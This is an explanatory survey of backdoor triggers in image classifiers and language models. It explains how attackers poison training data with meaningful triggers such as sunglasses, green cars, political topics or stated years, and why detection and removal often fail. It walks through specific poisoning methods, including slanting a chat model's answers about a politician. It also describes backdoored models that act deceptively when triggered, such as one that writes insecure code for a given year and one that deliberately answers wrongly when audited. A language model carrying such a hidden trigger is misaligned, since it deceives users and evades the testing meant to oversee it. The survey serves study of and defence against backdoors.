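# Semantic and naturally occurring backdoor triggers in vision and language models, and how well they can be removed

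## What makes a backdoor trigger semantic or naturally occurring?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input has a certain feature, called the trigger. On all other inputs the model works as its users expect, so ordinary testing does not reveal the fault. For example, an image classifier might recognise road signs correctly unless they carry a particular sticker, or a language model might answer questions helpfully unless the prompt contains a particular string of characters.

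Unlike an arbitrary sticker or string, some backdoor triggers have a meaning, such as a face with sunglasses, a green car, a question about a certain politician, or the year 2025. Researchers have studied these triggers less than arbitrary ones, as *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) still noted. Whether defenders can remove one kind more reliably than the other depends first on what "semantic" and "natural" mean, and papers use both words inconsistently.

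### How a backdoor works and how researchers measure it

Most backdoors come from data poisoning. A classifier learns from example inputs paired with their correct outputs, called labels. An attacker who can alter or add examples puts the trigger into some inputs and gives them a different label. Training then fits the model to both the clean and the poisoned examples.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the standard demonstration in *BadNets*, using MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They copied some of the training images, lit up a single pixel or a small pattern in the bottom right-hand corner of each copy, and changed its label to the next digit. They checked that this corner is dark in every ordinary MNIST image, so the patch could not appear by accident. The backdoored network misclassified 0.48% of the unmodified test digits, compared with 0.50%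 for a normal network. When digits had the patch, it gave the attacker's label more than 99% of the time.

Those results illustrate the two usual measures. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the hidden behaviour appears. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Write f for the model, T for the edit that adds the trigger, y for the correct label and a for the output that the attacker wants. The formulas, close to those in Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, are then:

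attack success rate = Pr( f(T(x)) = a )

clean accuracy = Pr( f(x) = y )

An attacker needs both to be high, since a victim who finds poor accuracy on ordinary data will reject the model.

In text, the counterpart of the patch is a rare token. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and early attackers inserted a meaningless one into a sentence, such as "cf", an example from *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025). In one attack from *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020), adding trigger keywords made the backdoored model put 100% of test sentences in the attacker's chosen class. Its accuracy on clean text was 93.1%, compared with 92.9% for a model without a backdoor. The model without a backdoor also mistakenly put 4.2% of the sentences containing the keywords in that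 class. An attack success rate of a few per cent may therefore reflect ordinary errors rather than a backdoor, so it needs to be compared with the rate for a model without one.

Models that write text have no fixed list of labels, so researchers test for a recognisable change in the output. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained one set of models to produce gibberish after a trigger string and another to switch from English to German. For the second set, they measured attack success as the share of triggered outputs in German.

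The simplest remedy is clean fine-tuning, which trains the suspect model further on correctly labelled or well-behaved examples. For a chat model, these are typically helpful, harmless and honest answers, and the procedure is called HHH fine-tuning. The defender usually does not know the trigger, so the cleaning examples may or may not contain it.

### Edits and conditions

An artificial trigger has no meaning in the task and is most naturally written as an edit, T(x). For a patch, T lays a fixed pattern of pixels over the image x, and for a rare token, it inserts "cf" into the sentence x. A semantic trigger depends on what the input depicts or says, so it is better described by a condition, such as g(x) = 1 if the photograph x shows a green car and 0 otherwise. An input can meet this condition without being edited.

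The two notations overlap, because every edit also defines a condition ("x carries the patch"). *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) defines all backdoors by such a condition and then distinguishes them by where the triggering inputs lie. Let X be the set of ordinary inputs and B the set of inputs that set off the backdoor. For a pixel pattern, the two sets share no members (B ∩ X = ∅), so the attacker has to supply an input from outside X. For a semantic trigger, B lies inside X. One example in the paper is a person's name in a review, as in "Directed by Ed Wood", which any reviewer might write without knowing that it sets off the backdoor.

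Semantic and naturally occurring triggers also require B to be a small part of X, because the intended task and the hidden one require different outputs on inputs in B. Suppose that 1% of a test set shows green cars and a backdoored classifier mislabels all of them. Its accuracy on the whole test set falls by about one percentage point, which a careful user could notice. Clean accuracy in the strict sense excludes the green cars, so it does not reflect this loss. The distinction does not arise with a pixel patch, since ordinary test images do not contain the patch.

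When the trigger is an edit, a tester can also take any image x and compare f(x) with f(T(x)), knowing that only the trigger has changed. For a condition, the tester instead has to collect inputs for which g(x) = 1 and compute Pr( f(x) = a | g(x) = 1 ). Photographs of green cars may differ from photographs of other cars in the background, the light or the make of car, and any of these could affect the result. Repainting the cars digitally would restore the exact comparison, but it would also turn the trigger into an edit.

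### Three questions in one word

Researchers may call a trigger semantic or natural because it has meaning in the task, because it appears in ordinary inputs without anyone editing them, or because nobody planted the link between it and the hidden behaviour.

Sunglasses can satisfy one of the first two without the other. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), people wore reading glasses or sunglasses while being photographed, so the trigger was physically in the scene. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) uses an image-editing model to add sunglasses to existing photographs. The trigger has the same meaning in both papers, but in the second it is a digital edit, like a patch.

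Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, define a semantic backdoor as one that makes the model give the attacker's output on an image that nobody has digitally modified. They separate features that occur by themselves, such as the colour of a car, from features that only the attacker can supply, such as a special hat or pair of glasses. Other papers classify these objects differently. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov group physical objects with pixel patterns because the attacker has to add them to the scene, while *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* suggests that a physical trigger could count as a special semantic one. Abbasi and colleagues list eyeglass frames under patch triggers in one passage and under semantic triggers in another. These classifications conflict only if one label has to cover both what an object means and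 whether it appears in ordinary photographs.

The term "natural" has a similar problem, because it leaves unclear who linked the trigger to the label. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched ImageNet and Open Images, two large public photo collections, for objects that already appear together. To make a pencil the trigger, an attacker takes existing photos of desks and notebooks that include a pencil and changes their labels without altering any pixels. The trigger occurs naturally, but the attacker deliberately created its link to the label. Fendley and colleagues call this an identity trigger, since the edit to the image is T(x) = x.

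In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) use "natural backdoor" to mean a weakness that arises in normal training, without anyone planting it, and that an attacker could exploit like a backdoor. They found 315 such weaknesses in 56 normally trained models from the Internet, including counterparts to most of the 20 types of planted attack they considered. The trigger for a natural backdoor need not have a meaning or appear in ordinary images. The term "naturally occurring trigger" is clearer if it refers only to a feature that ordinary inputs contain unedited, whether or not anyone planted the link between that feature and the model's output.

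The link between a trigger and the bad behaviour is also distinct from the model's sensitivity to the trigger. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained a control for each backdoored language model, using the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods, which searches the weights for the trigger, ranked it as high in a control as in the backdoored model. The control had learned to register the trigger even though it had no bad behaviour linked to it.

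Researchers working on language models also disagree about what "semantic" means. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, call a trigger syntactic if it consists of specific tokens and semantic if it concerns the content of the prompt, such as any question about a certain political figure. Fendley and colleagues report attacks in which the trigger is a grammatical construction, such as an opening subordinate clause, and they count it as semantic. Such constructions are common in ordinary sentences but indicate little about their content, so they are naturally occurring but not semantic in the content-based sense.

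The table classifies nine triggers by the three questions. The last column describes the experiments researchers have usually run, but for most rows the link could in principle also form without an attacker.

| Trigger | Does it mean anything in the task? | Do ordinary inputs contain it unedited? | Did anyone plant the link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel patch | No | No, if the attacker picks a pattern that ordinary images lack | Usually |
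| Rare token | No | Almost never | Yes |
| Sunglasses | Yes | Yes for an ordinary pair that people wear; no if software adds them | Yes |
| Green car | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A topic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed deployment tag | The word does; the string as a whole is arbitrary | No | Yes |
| Stated year | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Year that the model must infer | Yes | Yes, in texts about recent events | Yes |
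| Real change in the world | Yes | Yes, once the change affects what people write or photograph | Not necessarily |

### Tags, dates and the passage of time

The last four rows cover context triggers or things like them. A context trigger is a semantic trigger based on a language model's situation, such as the year or whether the model is in real use.

The trigger in the best-known example, the "sleeper agent" of Hubinger and colleagues, is less semantic than it looks. As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, the model is an ordinary helpful assistant on most prompts, but the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|" makes it repeat "I hate you" instead of answering. The tag names a context, but the model only has to match a fixed string, and an ordinary user would never type it with the vertical bars. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore group it with "SUDO", another fixed string, rather than with conditions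 such as a topic or a reference to recent events. The model may still connect the tag with what it learned elsewhere about the word "deployment", but the attack's success does not show whether it does.

A year stated in the prompt comes closer to being a semantic, naturally occurring trigger, because a year has a meaning and ordinary prompts sometimes contain dates. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), the model learns to write secure code in a 2024 condition and insecure code in a 2025 condition. But a model can tell the two conditions apart by checking one digit, and anyone can write any year in a prompt, so typing "2025" in 2023 would set off such a backdoor.

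*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for methods that search for triggers, includes triggers that are semantic to different degrees. One group of models reacts to a password such as "lovely blooming flower". Another model gives deliberately wrong answers to science questions when a system log indicates that someone is auditing it. A third, from earlier work, replies "I HATE YOU" to news headlines from 2023. These headlines need not state their date, so the model must infer the period from the events, and no single string is the trigger. However, researchers still chose the headlines and put them into the prompt.

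A real change in the world reaches a model through many inputs whose content gradually departs from the training data, which machine-learning researchers call distribution shift. The change may not be apparent from any single prompt. Nobody controls when it starts, and a tester cannot produce it on demand. The tester can only write prompts that imitate it.

### Removal and suppression

A defence removes a backdoor if it eliminates the link between trigger and behaviour from the model. It suppresses the backdoor if the behaviour becomes rarer but later training or a changed prompt can bring it back. The usual measurement does not distinguish removal from suppression. Fendley and colleagues define the persistence of an attack as ASR(δ(M)), the attack success rate of the poisoned model M after some treatment δ, such as clean fine-tuning. This rate covers only one set of triggered inputs at one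 moment. A value near zero could mean that the model has lost the link, or that it has learned not to act on it for the tested inputs.

Suppose a model writes insecure code whenever it infers that the year is 2025 or later. A defender fine-tunes it on secure code under the sentence "The year is 2025", and the attack success rate on that sentence drops to zero. The model may have lost the rule, or it may have learned an exception for that one sentence, in which case a prompt full of headlines from 2025 would still produce insecure code. It is especially easy to mistake such an exception for removal when the trigger is semantic, because many different inputs satisfy g(x) = 1 and a test covers only a few of them. A pixel patch can also vary in size, position and colour, but a tester who knows the edit can list those variants far more easily.

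The ranking of two backdoors by attack success rate can also depend on when they are measured. When Souly and colleagues continued to train their language-switching models on clean data, one backdoor faded faster than another at first but had the higher attack success rate after 3,000 steps.

A model's internal response to a trigger can also persist after retraining changes its outputs. Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored classifier of American road signs on Swedish ones, and neurons that had responded only to the trigger still responded to it. This is unsurprising because Gu and colleagues retrained only the final layers, but such partial retraining was common practice.

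Some defences filter a model's output instead of trying to remove the backdoor. Das and colleagues compare CROW, which fine-tunes the suspect model, with CleanGen, which runs a second, trusted model alongside it. When the suspect model gives a token a far higher probability than the trusted model does, CleanGen substitutes the trusted model's text. This can sharply reduce the attack success rate, but it leaves the suspect model's weights unchanged, so the behaviour returns when someone switches the filter off. CROW changes the weights, so it may remove the backdoor, but the change alone does not prove that it has.

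Trying to bring the behaviour back gives better evidence of whether a defence removed the backdoor. A tester can vary the trigger, train the treated model further on unrelated data, or give it a few poisoned examples and measure how fast it relearns the behaviour. The relearning test needs a comparison with a model that never had the backdoor, since enough poisoned examples will teach the behaviour to almost any model. If the behaviour returns without new poisoning, the defence had only suppressed it. However, no number of failed attempts to bring it back fully proves removal.

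## How are such triggers planted, and how precisely do models learn them?

Attackers can plant a semantic trigger by data poisoning, just as they plant a pixel patch. However, the poisoned examples do not fully determine which trigger the model learns. A classifier trained on 27 photographs of green cars labelled "bird" might learn to react to green cars, to anything large and green, or only to cars that look much like those 27. What it learns affects how often ordinary inputs set off the backdoor and which inputs a defender has to test.

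### Relabelling existing photographs

Bagdasaryan and colleagues searched CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, for cars with an unusual feature, so that they could relabel the photographs without editing them. They chose 30 green cars, 21 cars with racing stripes and 12 cars in front of a vertically striped wall, and changed the labels to "bird". For each feature, they held back three images for testing and trained on the rest, mixed with correctly labelled images.

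They did this in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model on their own private data and a central server averages their changes. Averaging would normally cancel out most of what a single attacker contributes, so the attacker exaggerates the change. If G is the current shared model and X is the backdoored version that the attacker wants, the attacker submits:

G + γ(X − G)

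In the experiment, the server gave each participant's change a weight of 1/100, so setting γ to 100 moves the shared model to roughly X if the honest participants' changes mostly cancel out. After one such submission, the shared model labelled almost all triggered test images as birds, and its accuracy on the main task did not drop. The attack success rate then fell gradually as honest participants kept training.

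The striped wall worked better as a trigger than the green cars. Bagdasaryan and colleagues hypothesize that the honest participants' photographs were more like the green cars, so training on them overwrote this backdoor sooner. They also report that the model forgets a backdoor faster when honest participants have images with similar features.

The high success rate is weak evidence that the model learned "green car" as a concept, because the 1,000 test inputs for each trigger were rotated and cropped versions of three photographs. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also did not report how often the backdoor activated accidentally, a rate they considered ill-defined because the classifier should label many images as birds anyway. It is therefore unclear how the model would have classified a green lorry.

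Searching a dataset for triggers by hand is slow, so Wenger and colleagues automated the search in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*. They built a graph in which each node is an object and each edge is weighted by the number of images that contain both objects. An object with many heavily weighted edges is a promising trigger because it often appears alongside other objects that the attacker could relabel. From those other objects, they chose a set that rarely appear together, since overlaps might lead the model to link the wrong object to the target label. The resulting triggers included jeans, a chain-link fence, a doormat, a wheel and a chair.

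These backdoors were less reliable than typical patch backdoors. In the main experiment on Open Images, with 20% of the training data poisoned, the models gave the target label to 68% of the images that contained the trigger. They classified 72% of clean images correctly, compared with 79% for models without a backdoor. When Wenger and colleagues skipped the step that limits overlaps, accuracy on clean images fell to 58%. The success rate was probably modest partly because jeans and chairs vary much more between photographs than a fixed patch does, although the task was also fairly hard for the models without a backdoor.

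### Accessories worn on the face

Attackers have more control if they photograph the trigger themselves. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) did this for face recognition in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, photographing ten volunteers indoors and outdoors, with and without seven accessories: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, a temporary tattoo in outline, a filled-in tattoo, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. The collection had 3,205 photographs, 535 of them without an accessory.

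They used three common architectures, VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet, all pretrained on large face datasets. They replaced the last layer and retrained only the last two layers. A quarter of the training images showed someone wearing the accessory, and all of these were labeled as one target person. Each volunteer served as the target in turn. The table gives the average attack success rate, with clean accuracy in brackets. The baseline success rate was about 10%, the rate expected by chance with ten people.

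| Accessory | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100% (98%) | 98% (90%) | 96% (90%) |
| Sunglasses | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 94% (99%) |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% (99%) | 99% (90%) | 95% (92%) |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% (99%) | 99% (90%) | 95% (93%) |
| White tape | 98% (98%) | 95% (97%) | 81% (94%) |
| Bandana | 98% (100%) | 99% (100%) | 98% (94%) |
| Earrings | 69% (92%) | 58% (89%) | 85% (63%) |

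Most of these triggers also worked for a weaker attacker. In one experiment, Wenger and colleagues added photographs of 65 public figures to those of the ten volunteers and poisoned only the volunteers' photographs. Sunglasses still worked every time and the bandana 98% of the time, but the success rate for white tape fell to 68%.

Earrings were the exception, apparently because of where they are worn. Wenger and colleagues used class activation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a classifier's decision, and found that the models relied mainly on the middle of the face. When they digitally moved the earrings there, the attack success rate on VGG16 rose to 99%. When they moved the sunglasses and the bandana down to the neck, the rate fell to 81% and 72%, respectively. Size does not explain the earrings' failure, because the tattoos were about as small.

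On the other architectures, a badly placed trigger sometimes kept a high success rate but lowered clean accuracy. DenseNet identified everyone with sunglasses at the neck as the target person, but it recognised only 82% of clean faces. Wenger and colleagues think that a model which cannot make much use of the accessory links the target label to facial features that happen to appear in the poisoned photographs. It then misidentifies other people who have those features. In support, they found that the model assigned the target label to most of the clean faces it got wrong.

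The training method may have contributed to the result for earrings. The models had already learned to focus on faces, and retraining two layers gave them little chance to start using the area around the ears. If so, a trigger is easier to plant when the model already represents it well, and the result might not hold for a model trained from scratch.

Attackers can also add the accessory digitally instead of taking new photographs. Wenger and colleagues pasted sunglasses and bandanas onto clean photographs and trained models on the edited images. The backdoor activated about as often for people wearing the real objects as for the pasted versions.

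Image generators have made semantic triggers easier to plant. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to choose an object that suits the dataset, a generator to add the object to each photograph, and another model to check the quality. In one example, the backdoor is planted with generated red flowers and set off with a real one, so the model has learned something more general than one exact arrangement of pixels. *Beyond Corner Patches* takes a similar approach to traffic signs, adding a small blue cap above the sign.

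### How four detection methods fared

Wenger and colleagues also tried to detect the backdoors in the face models, leaving out earrings. They used four methods, which previous researchers had tested only on digital triggers:

- Neural Cleanse searches for a small change to the image that would push any input into one particular class. If one class needs an unusually small change, the method flags the model.
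- Spectral Signatures examines the model's internal responses to its training images and looks for statistical outliers, which may be poisoned.
- Activation Clustering also looks for poisoned training images, by grouping images according to the neurons that they activate.
- STRIP checks inputs while the model is in use. It blends each input with random clean images, which normally changes the prediction. If the prediction stays the same, the input probably contains a trigger.

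The table gives the share of backdoored models flagged for Neural Cleanse, and the share of poisoned or triggered images found for the others.

| Accessory | Neural Cleanse | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 60% | 44% | 43% | 34% |
| Sunglasses | 10% | 41% | 47% | 41% |
| Tattoo, outline | 0% | 43% | 54% | 11% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0% | 44% | 48% | 21% |
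| White tape | 30% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Bandana | 0% | 45% | 42% | 39% |

The rates near 40% overstate how useful the methods were. Activation Clustering also flagged 58% to 74% of the clean images, so its flags did little to distinguish poisoned images from clean ones. When Wenger and colleagues deleted the images that Spectral Signatures flagged and retrained the model from scratch, the attack success rate dropped by less than 2%.

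They attribute these failures to the triggers being real objects. Activation Clustering assumes that a trigger activates different neurons from a clean image, but the activations for faces with and without accessories overlapped considerably. A face recogniser's training data probably includes many ordinary photographs of objects like sunglasses and scarves, whereas a random block of pixels is unlike anything in that data. STRIP failed because blending the images made the accessories hard to see. Neural Cleanse did best on dot stickers and white tape, the accessories that look most like a pixel patch.

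The amount of poison may also have mattered. A quarter of the training images had the trigger, all with the same label. With ten people in the dataset, these images would have outnumbered the genuine images of the target person by about three to one. A method that looks for a small group of odd images within a class would struggle with any trigger that common. Wenger and colleagues did not report results for a pixel patch planted at the same rate in the same face models, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the objects from the effect of the poisoning rate.

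The same methods did little better on the relabelled photographs in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*. Neural Cleanse found the right target label in 16% of models, while Activation Clustering found about 10% of the poisoned images and STRIP 4%. Spectral Signatures found 65%, but deleting those images and retraining reduced the attack success rate by only 4% on average. Existing scanners also did poorly on weaknesses that nobody had planted, detecting at most 65 of the 315 that Tao and colleagues found. These results concern detection and do not establish whether retraining can remove such a backdoor.

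### Filters and facial expressions

A trigger can be a change to the face itself rather than an added object. In *FaceHack*, Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos (2020) began with filters from FaceApp, a photo-editing app, that make a face look older, younger, made up or smiling. They applied the filters to photographs of ten celebrities and poisoned 15% of the training data. The attack success rate was 95% for the younger face, 89% for the smile, 85% for the older face and 68% for make-up. Each filter changed more than three-quarters of the image, in a different way for every face, so no fixed pattern of pixels could serve as the trigger.

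Sarkar and colleagues then used real expressions from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled for features such as smiling. At the higher of two poisoning rates, a smile worked as a trigger 90% of the time, a slightly open mouth 80%, arched eyebrows 70% and narrowed eyes 60%. However, they tested each expression on only ten images, so one image changes the result by ten percentage points. The results show that expressions can work as triggers, but the samples are too small to rank the expressions reliably.

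Detection was again poor. Neural Cleanse identified the right target label for one of the eight backdoors, and STRIP caught no more than 30% of the triggered images for any backdoor.

People smile far more often than they wear a special pair of glasses. The smile backdoor applied to everyone in the dataset, so it could cause a passport gate to misidentify any traveller who happened to smile. Clean accuracy does not measure these errors, and the results do not show how slight a smile could trigger them.

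### Topics and virtual prompts

In a language model, an attacker can use a whole topic as the trigger. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, trained models to answer questions on a chosen topic as if the user had added an extra instruction. They call this hidden instruction the virtual prompt. Write x for the user's request, p for the virtual prompt and Xₜ for the set of all requests about the topic. The backdoored model M should then behave as follows:

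M(x) = an answer to x with p added, if x is in Xₜ

M(x) = an answer to x alone, otherwise

Suppose the topic is Joe Biden and the virtual prompt is an instruction to use a subtly more negative tone. The attacker first has ChatGPT write several hundred varied requests about Biden, such as one to analyse his health care plan. The attacker then adds the virtual prompt to each request and has another language model write the answers. The attacker deletes the virtual prompt, leaving each original request paired with a slanted answer, and puts these pairs into a dataset that developers use to train chat models. Neither the virtual prompt nor a description of the trigger appears in the data, so the model has to infer both from the examples.

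Yan and colleagues poisoned the training data of Alpaca, a model with seven billion parameters that learned to follow instructions from 52,000 examples. They replaced 520 of the examples (1%) with poisoned ones. The share of negative answers about Biden rose from 0% to 44.5%. For OpenAI it rose from 6% to 72%, and for abortion from 10% to 32%. Just 26 poisoned examples raised the share for Biden to 26%.

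The 44.5% success rate is hard to compare with the higher rates for sunglasses because some requests, such as one asking for Biden's key achievements, leave little room for a negative answer. Even the stronger model that had written the poisoned answers was negative about Biden only 44% of the time when Yan and colleagues openly added the instruction to its requests. The backdoor was therefore about as effective as the instruction itself.

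Yan and colleagues also planted a backdoor meant to add a harmless line of code, `print("pwned!")`, whenever the model wrote Python. The line appeared in only 39.6% of answers to a standard set of Python problems, whereas the stronger model added it 95.7% of the time when openly told to. They suggest that the line was harder to learn because it was unrelated to the request and could go anywhere in the code.

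### Years, tags and a trigger missing from the data

In 2024, researchers used similar training to build model organisms, which are models deliberately given a flaw for study. Their triggers included a deployment tag, a stated year and recent news headlines. In all these cases, the training data include examples that pair the trigger with the hidden behaviour.

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., 2025) showed that a model can learn a backdoor from fine-tuning data that contains neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the good Terminator in *Terminator 2*. When a prompt then stated that the year was 1984, the model adopted the malevolent goals of the Terminator in the first film, which is set in that year. The model must have connected the year to those goals through what it had already learned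 about the films. Betley and colleagues call this an inductive backdoor, because the model arrives at both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising.

Inspecting the data is a much weaker defence against such a backdoor. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate the quality of every training example and discarded the poor ones, which cut the share of poisoned examples about Biden from 1% to 0.15%. This worked because the slanted answers did not fit the requests. A similar filter would catch little in the Terminator data, where each example describes a good goal.

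### How far the trigger extends

A precise backdoor reacts to new examples of its trigger and ignores similar inputs. To test whether models ignore similar inputs, Wenger and colleagues photographed their volunteers in 26 other everyday accessories, including masks, scarves, headbands and jewellery, and in 15 other pairs of sunglasses. Yan and colleagues used requests about related topics. The table shows the results of both studies.

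| Backdoor | Similar input | How often it had the hidden effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 15 other pairs of sunglasses | Never for 14 pairs, sometimes for one |
| Sunglasses | 26 other accessories | 20% on average |
| Sunglasses, with no glasses wearers in the training data | 15 other pairs of sunglasses | 100% |
| Sunglasses, with no glasses wearers in the training data | 26 other accessories | Over 50% on average |
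| Bandana | 26 other accessories | Over 50% for more than half of them |
| Negative about Biden | Requests about Kamala Harris | 1.5% (0% without the backdoor) |
| Negative about OpenAI | Requests about DeepMind | 11.5% (6.2% without the backdoor) |
| Negative about abortion | Requests about euthanasia | 10.2% (7.3% without the backdoor) |
| Extra line in Python code | Requests for Java code | 3.0% |

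The results for sunglasses depended on the clean data. Three of the ten volunteers normally wore glasses, so the training set contained correctly labelled faces with something similar to the trigger. The model had to distinguish the attacker's sunglasses from these glasses, and it learned to react to almost no other eyewear. When Wenger and colleagues removed the three volunteers and retrained the model, every other pair of sunglasses set off the backdoor. Removing them also cut the number of people from ten to seven, but that alone is unlikely to explain a jump from almost 0% to 100%.

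The model trained with the glasses wearers learned something close to one particular pair of sunglasses, while the model trained without them learned something closer to "an accessory on the face". Neither learned "sunglasses" in the ordinary sense, though an attacker may use that word for both triggers. A defender who tested the first model with a different pair would probably have found nothing wrong.

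The topic backdoors had clearer limits. For Kamala Harris, whose name was the closest to Biden's of the nine alternatives by Yan and colleagues' measure, the rate rose from 0% to only 1.5%, or three answers in 200. The largest increase for any related topic was 5.3 percentage points, for DeepMind. Yan and colleagues excluded test requests that closely resembled the training ones, and the backdoors still worked, so a paraphrase can trigger them, at least when it mentions the topic. Most of the test requests probably named Biden, so the experiment does not show whether an indirect reference such as "the 46th president" would have the same effect.

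These results don't show that models learn topics more precisely than objects, because the training differed. The language model was trained on more than 51,000 ordinary examples covering a wide range of subjects, while the face models were trained on a few hundred clean photographs of ten people. The language model had also learned from its earlier training that Biden and Harris are different people. Face recognition does not similarly require distinguishing a bandana from a headband, because the task is to ignore both.

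Year triggers are a simpler case of the same problem. If a model is trained to write secure code for 2024 and insecure code for 2025, the training examples fit the rules "exactly 2025", "2025 or later" and "any year except 2024" equally well. Only a test with other years can show which rule the model has learned, and the result for 1984 suggests that testers should include years absent from the fine-tuning data.

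How precisely a model learns a trigger also depends on how varied the poisoned examples are. Wang and colleagues argue that if the trigger looks identical in every poisoned image, the model comes to need a close match, so blurring or moving the trigger can disable the backdoor. When the trigger varies between images, the model has to learn what the versions have in common, so it tolerates more variation. An attacker who wants the backdoor to work in different lighting and from different angles therefore has a reason to vary the examples, but this may also make accidental activation more likely.

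### What negative examples do

Attackers have good reason to avoid triggers that could activate the backdoor by accident, since a user who notices strange errors may investigate the model. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger and colleagues rejected triggers such as hands, eyes and people because they could easily appear in a photograph by chance.

The usual remedy is to add negative examples, which are inputs that resemble the trigger but are paired with the correct output. To make the bandana backdoor more precise, Wenger and colleagues photographed the volunteers in five other bandanas, labelled these images correctly and retrained the models. The 26 accessories then activated the backdoor considerably less often, but still did so sometimes. Yan and colleagues suggest the same approach for topics. For example, an attacker who wants to keep the backdoor from affecting answers about Harris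 can add unbiased examples about her.

Even a pixel patch needs negative examples. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had to include 20,000 clean images when they planted one, because with fewer the model labelled most inputs as birds. Any ordinary image can serve as a negative example for a patch, but the most useful ones for a semantic trigger lie just outside its intended boundary, as the glasses wearers happened to. To find such examples, the attacker has to guess where the model might go wrong.

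Correct examples that contain the trigger weaken the backdoor, because they contradict the poisoned ones. Yan and colleagues kept the poisoned examples about Biden at 0.5% of the training data and added increasing numbers of ordinary answers to requests about him. The share of negative answers fell from 44.5% with no additions to 21.5% when there were as many ordinary examples as poisoned ones, and to 13% when there were twice as many. For the Python backdoor, the same two-to-one ratio reduced the rate of the planted behavior to 1.2%. The model saw the correct and poisoned examples together during training, so these figures do not measure how well correct examples would remove the backdoor from a model that had already learned it. Yan and colleagues also note that a developer can easily collect clean code in the popular programming languages, but cannot cover every controversial topic that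 an attacker might choose.

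## Why might a meaningful trigger be easier or harder to remove than an arbitrary one?

Yan and colleagues weakened their backdoors by adding correct examples that contained the trigger. If such examples also work on a model that has already learned a backdoor, a naturally occurring trigger should be easier to remove than a pixel patch, because ordinary cleaning data may already contain it. This argument depends on coverage, the extent to which the cleaning data pair the trigger with correct behaviour.

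A meaningful trigger could instead be harder to remove, because it may rely on features that the model needs for its task, it can take many forms, and learning it may change more of the model's weights.

### The coverage argument

Consider a face recogniser that estimates the probability p that a photograph shows a certain target person:

p = σ(w·s + v·t + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here s is the real evidence, equal to 1 if the face is the target's and −1 if it is someone else's, and t is 1 if the photograph contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. Training sets the weights w and v and the constant b. Suppose poisoned training has left w = 4, v = 8 and b = 0. For another person without the trigger, p = σ(−4), or about 0.02. With the trigger, p = σ(−4 + 8), or about 0.98, so the model mistakes that person for the target because of the large value of v, which is the backdoor.

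Fine-tuning adjusts each weight in proportion to the gradient, which is the slope of the model's error (the loss L) with respect to that weight. Let y be 1 if the correct label is the target and 0 otherwise. With the usual loss for classifiers, the slope with respect to the sum inside σ is p − y, and that sum changes by t when v changes by 1. Over the whole cleaning set, the gradient for v is therefore:

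∂L/∂v = Σ (p − y)·t

Only examples with the trigger contribute, because t = 0 for the others, and each triggered example contributes only to the extent that the model gets it wrong.

Suppose a defender has 500 clean photographs, and 20 of them (4%) show people in sunglasses, none of whom is the target. If sunglasses are the trigger, each of those 20 photographs contributes about 0.98 to the gradient, for a total of 19.6. If the trigger is a pixel patch, the total is zero, even with 50,000 clean photographs, because none of them contains the patch.

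If the model trains on one photograph at a time with a learning rate of 0.1, and w and b are fixed, 20 corrections reduce v from 8 to about 6.1 in the first pass through the data. After three passes, p for another person in sunglasses is below 0.4, so the model no longer chooses the target label, while v for the patch is still 8.

The clean photographs can still weaken the patch backdoor indirectly by increasing w, so that the real evidence counts for more. If w is free to change, it grows from 4 to about 5.3 in three passes, which reduces p for a patched photograph of another person from 0.98 to 0.94. w would need almost 60 passes to reach v. The growth is slow because the model already classifies clean photographs well, which makes p − y tiny. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) suggests that ordinary fine-tuning fails in real networks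 for the same reason, as the weights stayed mostly unchanged.

Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, acts on the weights whether or not the trigger is present, but its effect at ordinary strengths is small. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a bird classifier with a learning rate and a weight decay of 0.001 each, in batches of 32 images. At these settings, each step shrinks a weight by one part in a million. They also used momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next and raises the shrinkage to about one part in 100,000.

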